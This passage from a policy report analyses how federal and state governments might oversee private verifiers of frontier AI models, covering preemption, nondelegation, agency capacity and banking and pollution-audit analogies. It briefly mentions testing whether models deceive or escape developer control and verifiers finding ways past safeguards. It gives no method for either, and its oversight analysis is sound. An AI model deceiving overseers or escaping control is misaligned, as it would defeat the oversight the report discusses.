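The first meaning is more natural. In July the sponsors also dropped language from the June draft that would have barred states from "continuing in effect" the laws it covered. But their stated purpose supports the second. According to the Ripon Advance, their summary promised uniform national standards that would avoid a patchwork of state rules, and leaving three different state laws in force would not achieve that. Section 9 forbids states to "enforce" as well as "adopt" the laws it covers, although "enforce" could refer only to laws they pass later. Since 2016 the Supreme Court has said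 that judges should read the words of an explicit preemption clause without a presumption in the state's favor.

| State law | If "new" means later in time | If "new" means additional to federal duties |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (compulsory audits) | Probably survives | Survives only where it matches the federal duties |
| California SB 53 and New York's frontier law (disclosure and incident reports) | Survive | Survive only where they match the federal duties |
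| California SB 813 (voluntary IVOs) | Survives | Probably survives |
| California AB 1405 (auditor registry) | Survives | Probably survives |
| Connecticut SB 5 (voluntary pilot) | Survives | Probably survives |
| Virginia SB 384 and HB 797 (study) | Survive | Survive |

Illinois's position is uncertain even under the first meaning, because its audit duty is already law but doesn't begin until 2028. If Congress enacted section 9 in March 2027, a developer could argue that the duty was still new because it had never bound anyone. Illinois would answer that it had already adopted the law. Illinois's argument seems better, but a cutoff date in the bill would remove the doubt.

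Under the second meaning, Illinois would lose part of its law. Some developers would need an audit under Illinois law but not under federal law, because they spend too little on AI to meet the federal threshold. Section 9 protects every developer of an AI model, however small, so if Illinois's duty counted as additional, nobody could require these companies to have an audit. Illinois could also no longer require an audit of compliance with its own disclosure rules.

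The voluntary programs in California and Connecticut are safer, because developers that don't take part have no obligations under them. Connecticut does require participants to act on a verifier's corrections if they want to use the verification in court. That is more like a condition of receiving a benefit than an obligation, though a developer might argue otherwise. Future laws would be more vulnerable. Virginia could license verifiers after its study, but under either meaning it could not require developers to hire them.

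### Rules for auditors instead of developers

Section 9 prohibits only obligations on developers, so on its face California's registry of auditors under AB 1405 would survive.

A developer would argue that the distinction is artificial. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell certain audits in California, so a rule for auditors limits whom a developer may hire. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouse operations, but California banned the sale of meat from pigs that couldn't walk, to discourage their slaughter. The Court held unanimously that California could not avoid preemption by regulating the sale instead of the slaughter.

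AB 1405's registry is easier to defend than California's meat ban because it leaves developers free to have no audit at all, whereas the ban effectively controlled how slaughterhouses handled their pigs. California's legal position would be weaker if it made audits compulsory through rules for other companies, for example by forbidding cloud companies to host any frontier model without a registered auditor's report.

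The registry could also conflict with federal licensing. Suppose Commerce licensed a verifier and California then removed it from the state registry. In *Sperry v. Florida* (1963), the Supreme Court held that Florida couldn't stop a federally registered patent agent from doing patent work just because he wasn't a member of the state bar. By the same reasoning, California probably couldn't prevent the verifier from doing its federal assessments. It could still exclude the verifier from audits done only to comply with state law.

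### Would there be a gap in oversight?

Section 9 has no effective date of its own, and a federal statute normally takes effect when the President signs it, so Americans for Responsible Innovation was right that the limits on states would begin immediately. How much protection people would lose in the meantime depends mostly on what "new" means.

Suppose the July text became law on March 1, 2027. If existing state laws survived, developers would keep publishing frameworks and reporting incidents under California's SB 53, and Illinois's audit duty would begin on schedule in January 2028. If those laws fell, the effects would differ by subject:

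- California could no longer require safety frameworks, and the federal duty to publish one would not apply until March 1, 2028. This gap would last a year.
- The Commerce Department would have until August 28, 2027, to create a system for reporting safety incidents, so developers might have nowhere to send a required report for about six months.
- Large developers would have to hire a federal compliance auditor by March 1, 2028, only two months after the Illinois duty would have begun.

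The gap in compliance audits would thus be quite short, although the federal deadline is for hiring an auditor and the report would come later. Disclosure would be affected more. Most large developers would probably leave their frameworks online during the missing year, but no state could fine them for violating those frameworks.

The gap would be longer for adequacy assessments, whatever "new" means. No state requires them yet, so section 9 would prevent any state from doing so, while the first regular federal IVO report might not arrive until August 2029. If a model caused a serious accident in 2027, California could not respond by making its voluntary IVO program compulsory for developers. Congress could prevent this by delaying section 9 until licensed IVOs had delivered their first reports. Trahan's November revision would avoid most of the problem.

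### Why a federal verifier must answer to an agency

The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give the verifiers. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give government power to a private body unless a public agency keeps control.

The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners agree on maximum working hours that would bind every other mine. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form," because the companies writing the rule could have interests opposed to those of the companies that had to obey it. Congress then passed a new coal law under which boards of producers could only propose minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that law in 1940.

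Horseracing has provided the most useful recent test. In 2020 Congress put a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission could reject the Authority's rules only if they were inconsistent with the statute. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2022 that this gave the commission too little control. Congress then let the commission change those rules and write its own, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the amended law in 2023.

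In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted the amended rulemaking system but objected to enforcement, because the Authority could investigate people and bring charges without the commission's approval. The Supreme Court set that decision aside in June 2025 and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider it in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had decided a few days earlier.

*Consumers' Research* concerned a private company that helps run a federal fund for phone and internet service. The company estimates how much money the fund will need, and the FCC uses the estimate to set the fee that telecommunications companies pay. The Court upheld this arrangement six to three. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, can revise its estimates and hears appeals from its decisions. The company could do most of the work of running the fund, and its estimates could take effect if the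 FCC did nothing for 14 days, as long as the FCC had the final decision.

The July FRONTIER Act would probably satisfy this test. The Under Secretary controls the IVO's license, and the IVO can criticize a developer but can't fine it or stop its model. Those decisions belong to the courts and the Secretary of Commerce.

The bill is weakest when a verifier makes a mistake. A developer must publish an unfavorable report within 30 days, and the bill gives developers no way to appeal the findings to the Under Secretary first. The Under Secretary can order another assessment but has no explicit power to correct the original. A quick appeal would make the verifier more clearly subordinate to the Under Secretary and be fairer to developers.

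A law that let a private verifier keep a model off the market would be much more likely to be struck down. If an IVO's refusal blocked a release and the developer could appeal only to the same IVO, a private organization would be making a binding decision about someone else's business, as the coal producers did. Congress could avoid the problem by treating the IVO's conclusion as a recommendation and having a federal official decide.

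Voluntary schemes can affect people who never agreed to them, although they look safer because no developer has to join. Under Ball's proposal, private bodies would write the standards that determine whether a developer gets protection from lawsuits, and a person injured by the developer's model would have no choice about taking part. A federal version would be easier to defend if the commission had to approve those standards and could change them, but Ball wants the commission to have less power than that.

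The federal doctrine doesn't apply to powers that states give to private bodies, but state constitutions often impose similar limits. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law that let a private foundation charge cotton growers for a program to eradicate boll weevils. States that copy Connecticut's pilot should therefore keep its requirement that each verifier sign an agreement with a public department, which can insist on stricter standards than the verifier proposed.

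## Which government has the staff, access and authority to judge verifiers

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a federal agency must stay in control of private verifiers, so it needs to understand their work. Suppose a verifier gives 20 amateurs a model's help with a laboratory task and compares them with 20 who work without it. If the help doubles the chance of success from 20% to 40%, a standard statistical test would detect the difference less than a third of the time. With 100 people in each group, it would detect it nearly 90% of the time. An overseer with nobody trained in statistics might accept a reassuring result from the smaller trial without realizing that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate.

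Many mistakes in a verifier's tests are harder to spot than a small sample. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that it is difficult to predict how people will misuse AI systems, and that experts disagree about the key risks and how they might arise. An overseer therefore needs some staff who have built such tests, and it helps if they can try the models.

### The federal testing center

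CAISI is the obvious federal candidate. Its parent agency, NIST, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for publishing the results. CAISI has also published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's in September 2025 and May 2026.

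Its funding in fiscal year 2026 is about $15 million, according to IFP, a think tank. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest comes from a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP estimates that an employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overhead. Its assumptions about contractors, computing and other costs imply roughly these staff sizes:

| Annual budget | Source of the figure | Staff it could support |
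|---|---|---|
| $15 million | Funding for 2026 | 33 |
| $27 million | The President's request for 2027 | 60 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all the AI-readiness work the administration has assigned to CAISI | 185 |

Even the largest budget would be modest by British standards. CAISI would receive $850 million a year if the United States gave it the same share of government spending that the United Kingdom gives its counterpart.

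But judging verifiers takes far fewer people than testing every important model. Ten developers might produce 30 audits and reports in a year. If three experts spent four weeks on each, the work would occupy about eight people full time. With four more people to handle licenses and investigations, the office would cost about $5.5 million a year. CAISI could afford this now, though it would have to give up about a third of its other work.

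CAISI's funding may also increase. FedScoop reported that in July Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because he couldn't yet know what the center would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Rep. Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment.

CAISI's leadership and independence are more worrying than its budget. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving NIST's director temporarily in charge (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to a report in The Information cited by Reuters (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). (The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because the administration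 calls AI "super intelligence.") By November the center still had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

Sen. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, had objected in June to reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing. In a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he argued that open findings help outside researchers and the companies that use AI. They would also help state overseers. An Illinois official, for example, could compare an auditor's results with CAISI's at no cost and ask about any large difference. The federal government may still have the same experts after the change, but outsiders can't use or check their work.

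### Voluntary testing under the June order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order on testing advanced models before release. It requires several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), to develop a classified way to measure how good models are at hacking. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

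None of the four state laws gives officials comparable access. But developers can refuse to take part under the order, which states that it doesn't authorize compulsory licensing or approval before release. The order also sets the threshold by hacking ability alone, so a model dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology might not qualify. The Congressional Research Service adds that the review period could be too short to find some risks, and that the order relies on existing funds.

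Federal agencies' access has also been uneven. IFP reports that the agency that helps defend the country's critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still couldn't use Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it.

The June order doesn't mention verifiers, but the results of the model tests under it could be a very good check on them. If a verifier had approved a model's safeguards against hacking and the NSA then easily got around them, the verifier's overseer would want to know. The order directs agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but doesn't mention state overseers. States may get help with their own cybersecurity, including access to some covered models, but they have no right to the test results.

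### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence brings private auditors into federal policy without a law. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29. Under the Accord, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

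The Accord originally had no deadlines. After the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3, the White House announced several:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
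| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The last commitment is also weaker than the others because it uses the word "aim".

Under the Accord, auditors assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). This sounds much more like checking compliance than checking whether the controls are adequate, so a company with weak controls could still pass. The minimum standards due in January could help, but they are internal, so each company apparently sets its own.

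Nobody in government has the job of judging these auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is correct. The board committee will receive the auditor's reports, but a board that wants a favorable report is a poor judge of whether the auditor was strict enough.

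The task force might fill this gap. It adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It has also asked the President's science advisers to evaluate risks including model control and accountability. The 120-day period ends in mid-February, about six weeks after the companies are due to have hired their auditors.

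The Accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding." The White House could publicly criticize a company that hadn't hired an auditor by New Year's Day, or treat it less favorably in other matters. AI companies depend on the government for contracts and export decisions. Missing the deadline would probably break no law, but a company that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor might violate ordinary laws against deception.

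Illinois's audit duty starts a year after the Accord, but the state can fine a company that ignores it. The two could work well together, because a developer that takes the Accord seriously would have a year of practice with outside auditors before its first compulsory audit. Illinois might also learn which auditors did careful work if their reports became public, but the Accord doesn't appear to require publication.

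### What the state agencies have to work with

California's Government Operations Agency has just over a year, until January 1, 2028, to publish its criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs). Sen. Jerry McNerney's announcement of SB 813 lists what the agency must do, including convening working groups on safety standards, but gives no budget or staff numbers. The state may still fund the work later, as states often do with new programs.

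Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection has less time, because its pilot begins in July 2027. The department already licenses occupations such as plumbing and pharmacy, so it knows how to examine applications and discipline license holders. Judging a test of whether a model can escape its developer's control is very different work, and the department would need to hire or borrow people who could do it. Two or three such people might be enough, because it would supervise at most five verifiers.

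Illinois has the clearest source of funding, since large developers share the cost of administering its law. If ten of them paid for a 12-person office like the one described above, each would owe about $550,000 a year, or roughly 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue. Illinois may not want such an office, because it doesn't approve auditors in advance. But its attorney general would still need experts to convince a court that an auditor was incompetent.

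California and Illinois can afford a few million dollars a year, and Connecticut probably can if it keeps the program small. Finding the people would be harder. If three states and the federal government each built a 12-person office, they would need 48 specialists, and AI companies could offer most of them much higher pay. California may have an advantage over the federal government in hiring, since many such specialists live near San Francisco. The states could share a small team while each agency makes its own licensing decisions.

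As of December 2026, the two levels compare roughly as follows:

| | Federal government | California, Connecticut and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $15 million for CAISI in 2026 | Developers share the cost in Illinois; McNerney's announcement gives no figure for California |
| Experts | CAISI's evaluators, plus the NSA and other agencies | State agencies that don't specialize in AI testing |
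| Unreleased models | Access if the developer agrees | No direct access under the verification laws |
| Classified knowledge | Extensive | Only what federal agencies share |
| Power over verifiers | None until Congress passes a law | California and Connecticut can remove an approved verifier; Illinois can penalize a developer without a valid audit |

The federal government knows much more about the models, while the states have more legal power over private verification. The FRONTIER Act would give a federal Under Secretary that power but wouldn't by itself supply the expert staff.

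### Findings too sensitive for fifty recipients

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Two days earlier, the White House said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

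Methods for breaking encryption algorithms should go to very few people, because criminals and foreign spies would pay a great deal for them. The NSA can judge such a discovery, warn the agencies that rely on the affected algorithms and keep the details secret. A state consumer protection department could do little with the details, and sharing them with it would risk a leak.

If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking a secret, independently of the others, telling all fifty states would create about a 40% chance of at least one leak. Telling only the three states with verification programs would lower that to about 3%, which might still be too high for a secret this valuable. Keeping everything in Washington is also risky, because collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target, as the Congressional Research Service warns.

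The Record reported that the US had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency on the discovery and that the agency had confirmed it was valid. The federal government was evidently willing to tell another government that could protect the information and use it. It could apply the same test to states, and it already gives some state officials security clearances for work such as counterterrorism.

Most verification doesn't require classified information. An auditor checking whether a developer ran its promised pathogen test needs the company's records, the test results and the name of whoever approved the release, which may be commercially sensitive but aren't classified. CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek also show that an agency can publish useful findings about a model's security weaknesses.

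The reply is weaker for adequacy assessments. Federal agencies know things about weapons that a verifier may not, such as where amateurs usually fail when making a pathogen. If a verifier tested only the easy steps, its results could be misleadingly alarming or reassuring. IFP expects CAISI to develop tests for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers with agencies such as the Department of Energy because they have this expertise. A state overseer could read the verifier's entire report without noticing that the test had missed the hardest step.

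The reports can also be dangerous. An IVO that found a way past a model's safeguards might have to describe the method so that the developer could fix the weakness. A state would need to see the method to check the IVO's finding, but holding a copy could make the state a target for theft.

One solution is to put such details in a separate annex that a federal office reviews. The office would tell the states whether the verifier's work was sound, without explaining how to defeat the safeguards. This seems much better than sending every state the full report or excluding the states from oversight.

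But the states would depend on an office that federal policy can quickly change. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it and gave it a stronger focus on national security and foreign AI. Its publications stopped in 2026, even as the administration was asking Congress to increase its budget. A future administration could likewise keep the office well funded but end its reviews for states. A state that wants a working second overseer should therefore have at least a few experts of its own. State governors and legislatures can change their priorities too, but they are unlikely to all do so in the same year.

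### Are there enough verifiers?

No government keeps a register of frontier AI verifiers yet, so any count is partly a guess. Dozens of accounting and cybersecurity firms could probably do a compliance audit if they hired a few frontier-safety experts. Desai describes a new service from the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The service combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. This is encouraging, though testing a company's AI agents is easier than deciding whether a frontier model could help cause a catastrophe.

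Far fewer organizations could lead an adequacy assessment. METR, which studies how well models complete long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which tests them for deception, are two of the best-known candidates. A reasonable guess is that five to 15 private organizations worldwide could assess at least one major catastrophic risk to a high standard.

Whether there are enough specialists depends on how many separate assessments the overseers demand. Suppose six developers each need two assessments a year, and each assessment occupies eight specialists for three months. Each assessment then takes two person-years of work, and all 12 take 24. If the qualified organizations had 60 suitable specialists between them, they could do this and still have time for research. If three overseers each insisted on their own assessments, the work would require 72 specialists, more than the organizations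 have.

The same verifiers could serve several overseers if those overseers accepted a single report, perhaps with a short supplement for each. Nothing in the California, Connecticut or Illinois laws appears to stop a verifier from working under more than one of them. Each overseer could still ask its own questions and repeat any test that looked doubtful. That would take specialists some time, but much less than repeating the whole verification.

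Conflicts of interest reduce the supply further. The organizations that know the most about frontier models often learned it by working with developers, so an overseer that disqualified every organization with such ties might have nobody competent left. It would be more practical to bar firms from assessing controls they helped design. Desai argues that such assessments deserve scrutiny, and California's rules for registered auditors will forbid them starting in 2029.

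The Accord could make this problem worse. Six companies had four weeks from the December meeting to hire auditors, and some will be tempted to ask the same firms to help write the minimum standards due in January. A firm that did both would later be a poor choice to judge those standards for California or Illinois.

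## Whether federal or state supervisors are stricter

An overseer with plenty of experts can still be lenient with the organizations it oversees. Nobody can yet compare how strictly federal and state overseers treat AI verifiers, because California's and Connecticut's programs haven't started and Congress has passed no law on this. Banking is a useful comparison because federal and state examiners have long taken turns inspecting the same American banks.

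### Two examiners for the same bank

A state-chartered bank also has a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A 1994 law let state examinations replace some federal ones so that banks would not be examined twice in the same year. Since then, state and federal examiners have taken turns examining most healthy state banks, with 12 or 18 months between examinations.

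Simply comparing federal and state ratings would be misleading, because banks choose their type of charter and weak ones may look for a lenient supervisor. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by using the rotation. Its timing doesn't depend on a bank's condition, so on average a bank should be about equally healthy when each examiner arrives. Both examiners also use the same scale, from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one in serious trouble. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners were clearly stricter:

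| Change in a bank's rating | Share by federal examiners | Share by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The gap was widest in the score for management, where examiners have the most discretion. Most examinations did not change the rating, so the yearly effect was modest. After a typical bank's first federal examination, downgrades exceeded upgrades by about seven percentage points. At the next state examination, upgrades exceeded downgrades by about five, reversing most of the change.

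Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits after a federal examination than after a state one, but their lending grew at the same rate.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether federal examiners had been too harsh by checking which banks later got into trouble. States with a wider gap between federal and state ratings had more bank failures, and their banks repaid less of the federal bailout money. Among individual banks, a one-standard-deviation increase in the past gap was associated with a 40% higher chance of severe distress. That result held after accounting for the bank's earlier ratings and for banks whose examiners disagreed a lot. These findings don't prove that leniency caused the trouble, because lenient supervisors weren't assigned to states at random.

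The rotation itself seems to have weakened supervision. Before it began, a bank typically faced both supervisors in every cycle. Afterward its ratings improved and it held slightly less capital than similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed. Supervision of AI verifiers could weaken in the same way if Commerce and California took turns inspecting them, because each verifier would face the stricter supervisor only half the time. Inspections by both every year would avoid this.

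### Why state examiners were more lenient

The local economy had the largest effect on the gap between federal and state ratings. The gap was about 50% wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and a similar fall in house price growth widened it by about 20%. State officials apparently hesitated to restrict local banks when jobs and loans were already scarce, which is also when strict supervision is most useful.

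States that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, also gave banks ratings closer to those of federal examiners. Having more examiners per bank, or a bigger budget relative to the assets they supervised, made no detectable difference. A state that wants to supervise AI verifiers well should therefore focus more on its examiners' training and experience than on their number.

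Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that corruption explained the gap. Examiners also didn't seem to go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them, since the more lenient states sent fewer examiners into private finance. But Agarwal and colleagues also treat such moves as a sign of skill, which weakens this evidence. If skilled examiners were stricter and those hoping for bank jobs were more lenient, the two effects could partly cancel out. In a 2012 draft, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues partly blamed capture by the industry for the gap. *Inconsistent Regulators*, the version published in 2014, found no support for self-interest and pointed to local economic conditions and, to a lesser extent, resources.

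For AI, concern for the local economy would mostly affect supervisors in California, where many developers are based. The banking result gives little reason to expect leniency from Illinois or Connecticut.

### What the state supervisors replied

The association of state bank supervisors, CSBS (2012), sharply criticized the draft, arguing that a harsher rating isn't necessarily more accurate and that federal and state examiners share their findings so often that a rating may not be attributable to either one. The first point is fair, and the evidence on later trouble only partly addresses it. The second probably means that the study understates the difference, because sharing findings should make the examiners' ratings more similar.

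The largest banks were mostly under federal supervision, and the more serious claim in CSBS's letter is that the largest ones taxpayers rescued in the financial crisis had never faced a formal enforcement action. In November 2008, Citigroup's federal supervisor was close to having to shut the group's national banks because they might run out of cash, yet it still rated their access to cash at 3, the middle of the scale.

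The banks in the rotation study were far smaller than Citigroup. In 1996 they averaged about $95 million in assets if the FDIC was their federal supervisor and $160 million if the Federal Reserve was. Frontier AI developers are more like Citigroup, because there are few of them and the government depends on some of their products. Federal strictness toward small banks is therefore weak evidence that a federal office would stand up to a leading developer or its verifier.

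Bank examiners also inspect the bank itself, so their job is closer to a verifier's than to an overseer's. An AI overseer would mostly judge another organization's inspection, and the study gives no direct evidence on whether federal or state supervisors do that better.

### Banks that changed supervisors

A bank can also leave a strict supervisor by changing its charter. If it exchanges a state charter for a national one, its supervisor becomes the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency. A national bank can likewise switch to a state charter.

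Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, found that banks got better ratings after switching between federal and state charters, in either direction. Among national banks with a mediocre rating of 3, about a third of those that stayed got an upgrade at the next examination, compared with two thirds of those that switched. Among state banks, about a third of those that stayed got an upgrade, compared with half of those that switched. Healthier banks might have been more likely to switch, so Rezende used differences in supervisors' fees to isolate the effect of switching, and still found a large effect. Banks that had switched also failed more often than others with the same rating. Apparently, both state and federal supervisors rated newcomers too generously.

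Colonial Bank in Alabama shows how letting banks choose their supervisor could go wrong. The OCC, its federal supervisor, found serious risks there in 2007 and was preparing a downgrade and an order to correct them. In June 2008, before the OCC issued the order, Colonial moved to a state charter. It failed in August 2009, one of the biggest bank failures of the financial crisis. The Cato Institute (2009) cited a Washington Post count of at least 30 banks that had escaped federal action since 2000 by moving to state supervision. But it defended the right to switch, arguing that supervisors behave more responsibly when banks can leave.

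Rosen (2005) offers some support for that view. Banks that switched supervisors generally kept or improved their returns, and their risk of failure didn't rise. Competition between supervisors can evidently remove pointless rules as well as useful ones.

Federal supervisors have competed for business too. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw savings institutions, got most of its income from the fees they paid. *Shopping for Bank Regulators* (Mullin 2019) describes accounts that the OTS used lax supervision to attract new institutions as its fee income fell. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to the OTS in 2007. The OTS let Countrywide change the terms of problem loans and delay foreclosures, which made the lender's finances look healthier than they were. The OTS also supervised Washington Mutual, whose failure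 was the largest of any bank in US history. Congress abolished the agency in 2010.

Funding may therefore matter as much as the level of government. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC don't charge banks for examinations, while the OCC and most state supervisors depend on fees. When Agarwal and colleagues extended their comparison to all banks, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were still stricter than the states. The OCC and the OTS were not clearly stricter once the comparison allowed for differences between banks and over time. Agarwal and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions from this last result, because those banks had chosen their supervisors.

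### Could a verifier shop for a lenient overseer?

A race to laxity among AI overseers would need three conditions. Verifiers could choose their overseer, the overseer would gain from being chosen, and its approval would count everywhere. The current laws and the July version of the FRONTIER Act compare as follows:

| | Can the verifier choose its overseer? | Does the overseer gain? | Does approval count everywhere? |
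|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No, only Commerce grants licenses | Not directly; the bill sets no license fee | Yes |
| California | Yes, it may apply there, elsewhere or both | Perhaps, if the state wants to attract the industry | No |
| Connecticut | Yes, as in California | Perhaps, if its pilot needs applicants | No |
| Illinois | No, because no official approves auditors | No | No |

No current law meets all three conditions. A verifier that found California lenient could seek designation there, but that designation wouldn't get it into Connecticut's pilot. Fathom's plan for mutual recognition would change that, and a state that gained fees or jobs from verifiers would then have a reason to be lenient.

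A single federal licensor would prevent this kind of shopping, though it could still be lenient for political reasons. Mullin reports a separate worry that a single supervisor may be too cautious, charge too much and produce fewer new ideas.

States could keep some competition by borrowing a rule from banking. Since 2009, federal supervisors have refused to consider a bank's request to switch supervisors while a serious enforcement action is pending, and Congress wrote similar limits into law in 2010. California could likewise refuse to designate a verifier that Connecticut was investigating.

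Even with a single federal licensor, all three conditions would hold between developers and verifiers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could choose among the licensed IVOs, the one it chose would earn the fee, and that IVO's report would satisfy the law nationwide.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should pick and pay an inspector comes from Gujarat, an industrial Indian state. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

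In practice, the system barely worked. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, which means many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group of 240 continued to hire its own auditors. For the other 233, the experiment changed several things at once over two years:

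- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat tests earned more.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat some readings at plants that had hired their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and other airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, the plants' auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

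The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditing firms that worked in both groups reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them, so the participation of more honest firms was only part of the reason at most. Plants in the reformed group then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the improvement at the dirtiest plants.

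The same state regulator oversaw both groups, so the improvement didn't depend on moving oversight to another level of government. But the regulator still mattered, because it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, which gave plants good reason to fear an honest report.

### Assigning AI verifiers

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which did the most good. It does suggest that some popular safeguards aren't enough by themselves, since Gujarat already had certification and compulsory rotation of auditors, and neither had stopped the false reports.

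The FRONTIER Act's ban on tying an auditor's fee to the result wouldn't remove the main conflict of interest, because the developer could still hire a different auditor the next year. The state laws also let developers choose their verifiers, so replacing state oversight with federal oversight would leave that conflict in place.

Either the federal government or a state could adopt something like the Gujarat system. Suppose six developers each need two assessments a year at $5 million each. The overseer could collect $60 million a year from the developers and assign qualified verifiers to them. For perhaps another $12 million, it could have different teams repeat a fifth of the work. The extra assessments that the Under Secretary could order under the FRONTIER Act would be a starting point.

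Developers might reasonably object to opening their most sensitive systems to a verifier they hadn't chosen. The overseer could let them reject a verifier on specific security grounds. Finding enough verifiers would be harder, since random assignment makes little difference if only two organizations can test for a particular danger.

Repeat tests would also be less conclusive than in Gujarat, where an engineer could take another sample from the same chimney. An overseer can recheck a compliance audit in a similar way, by checking whether a promised pathogen test took place. But in an adequacy assessment, two competent teams might honestly disagree, so planting weaknesses for verifiers to find would be a better way to catch careless work.

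### Federal registration of credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies are another warning against relying on federal oversight alone. Companies that issue securities usually choose and pay the agencies that rate those securities. A 2006 law set up a federal registration system under the Securities and Exchange Commission but barred the commission from regulating the agencies' rating methods. Registration began in 2007, after the agencies had given high ratings to many of the mortgage-backed securities that soon collapsed.

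Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest payment influenced credit ratings. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team. In the other, an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors rated the same companies, and their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

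In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, secured one of the early reforms, an agreement under which rating agencies would collect their fees up front. This made it harder for an issuer to withhold payment from an agency whose rating it disliked. Two years later, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to some securities, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law only ordered a study of the idea, so issuers could still choose their own agencies.

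### Insurance as an alternative

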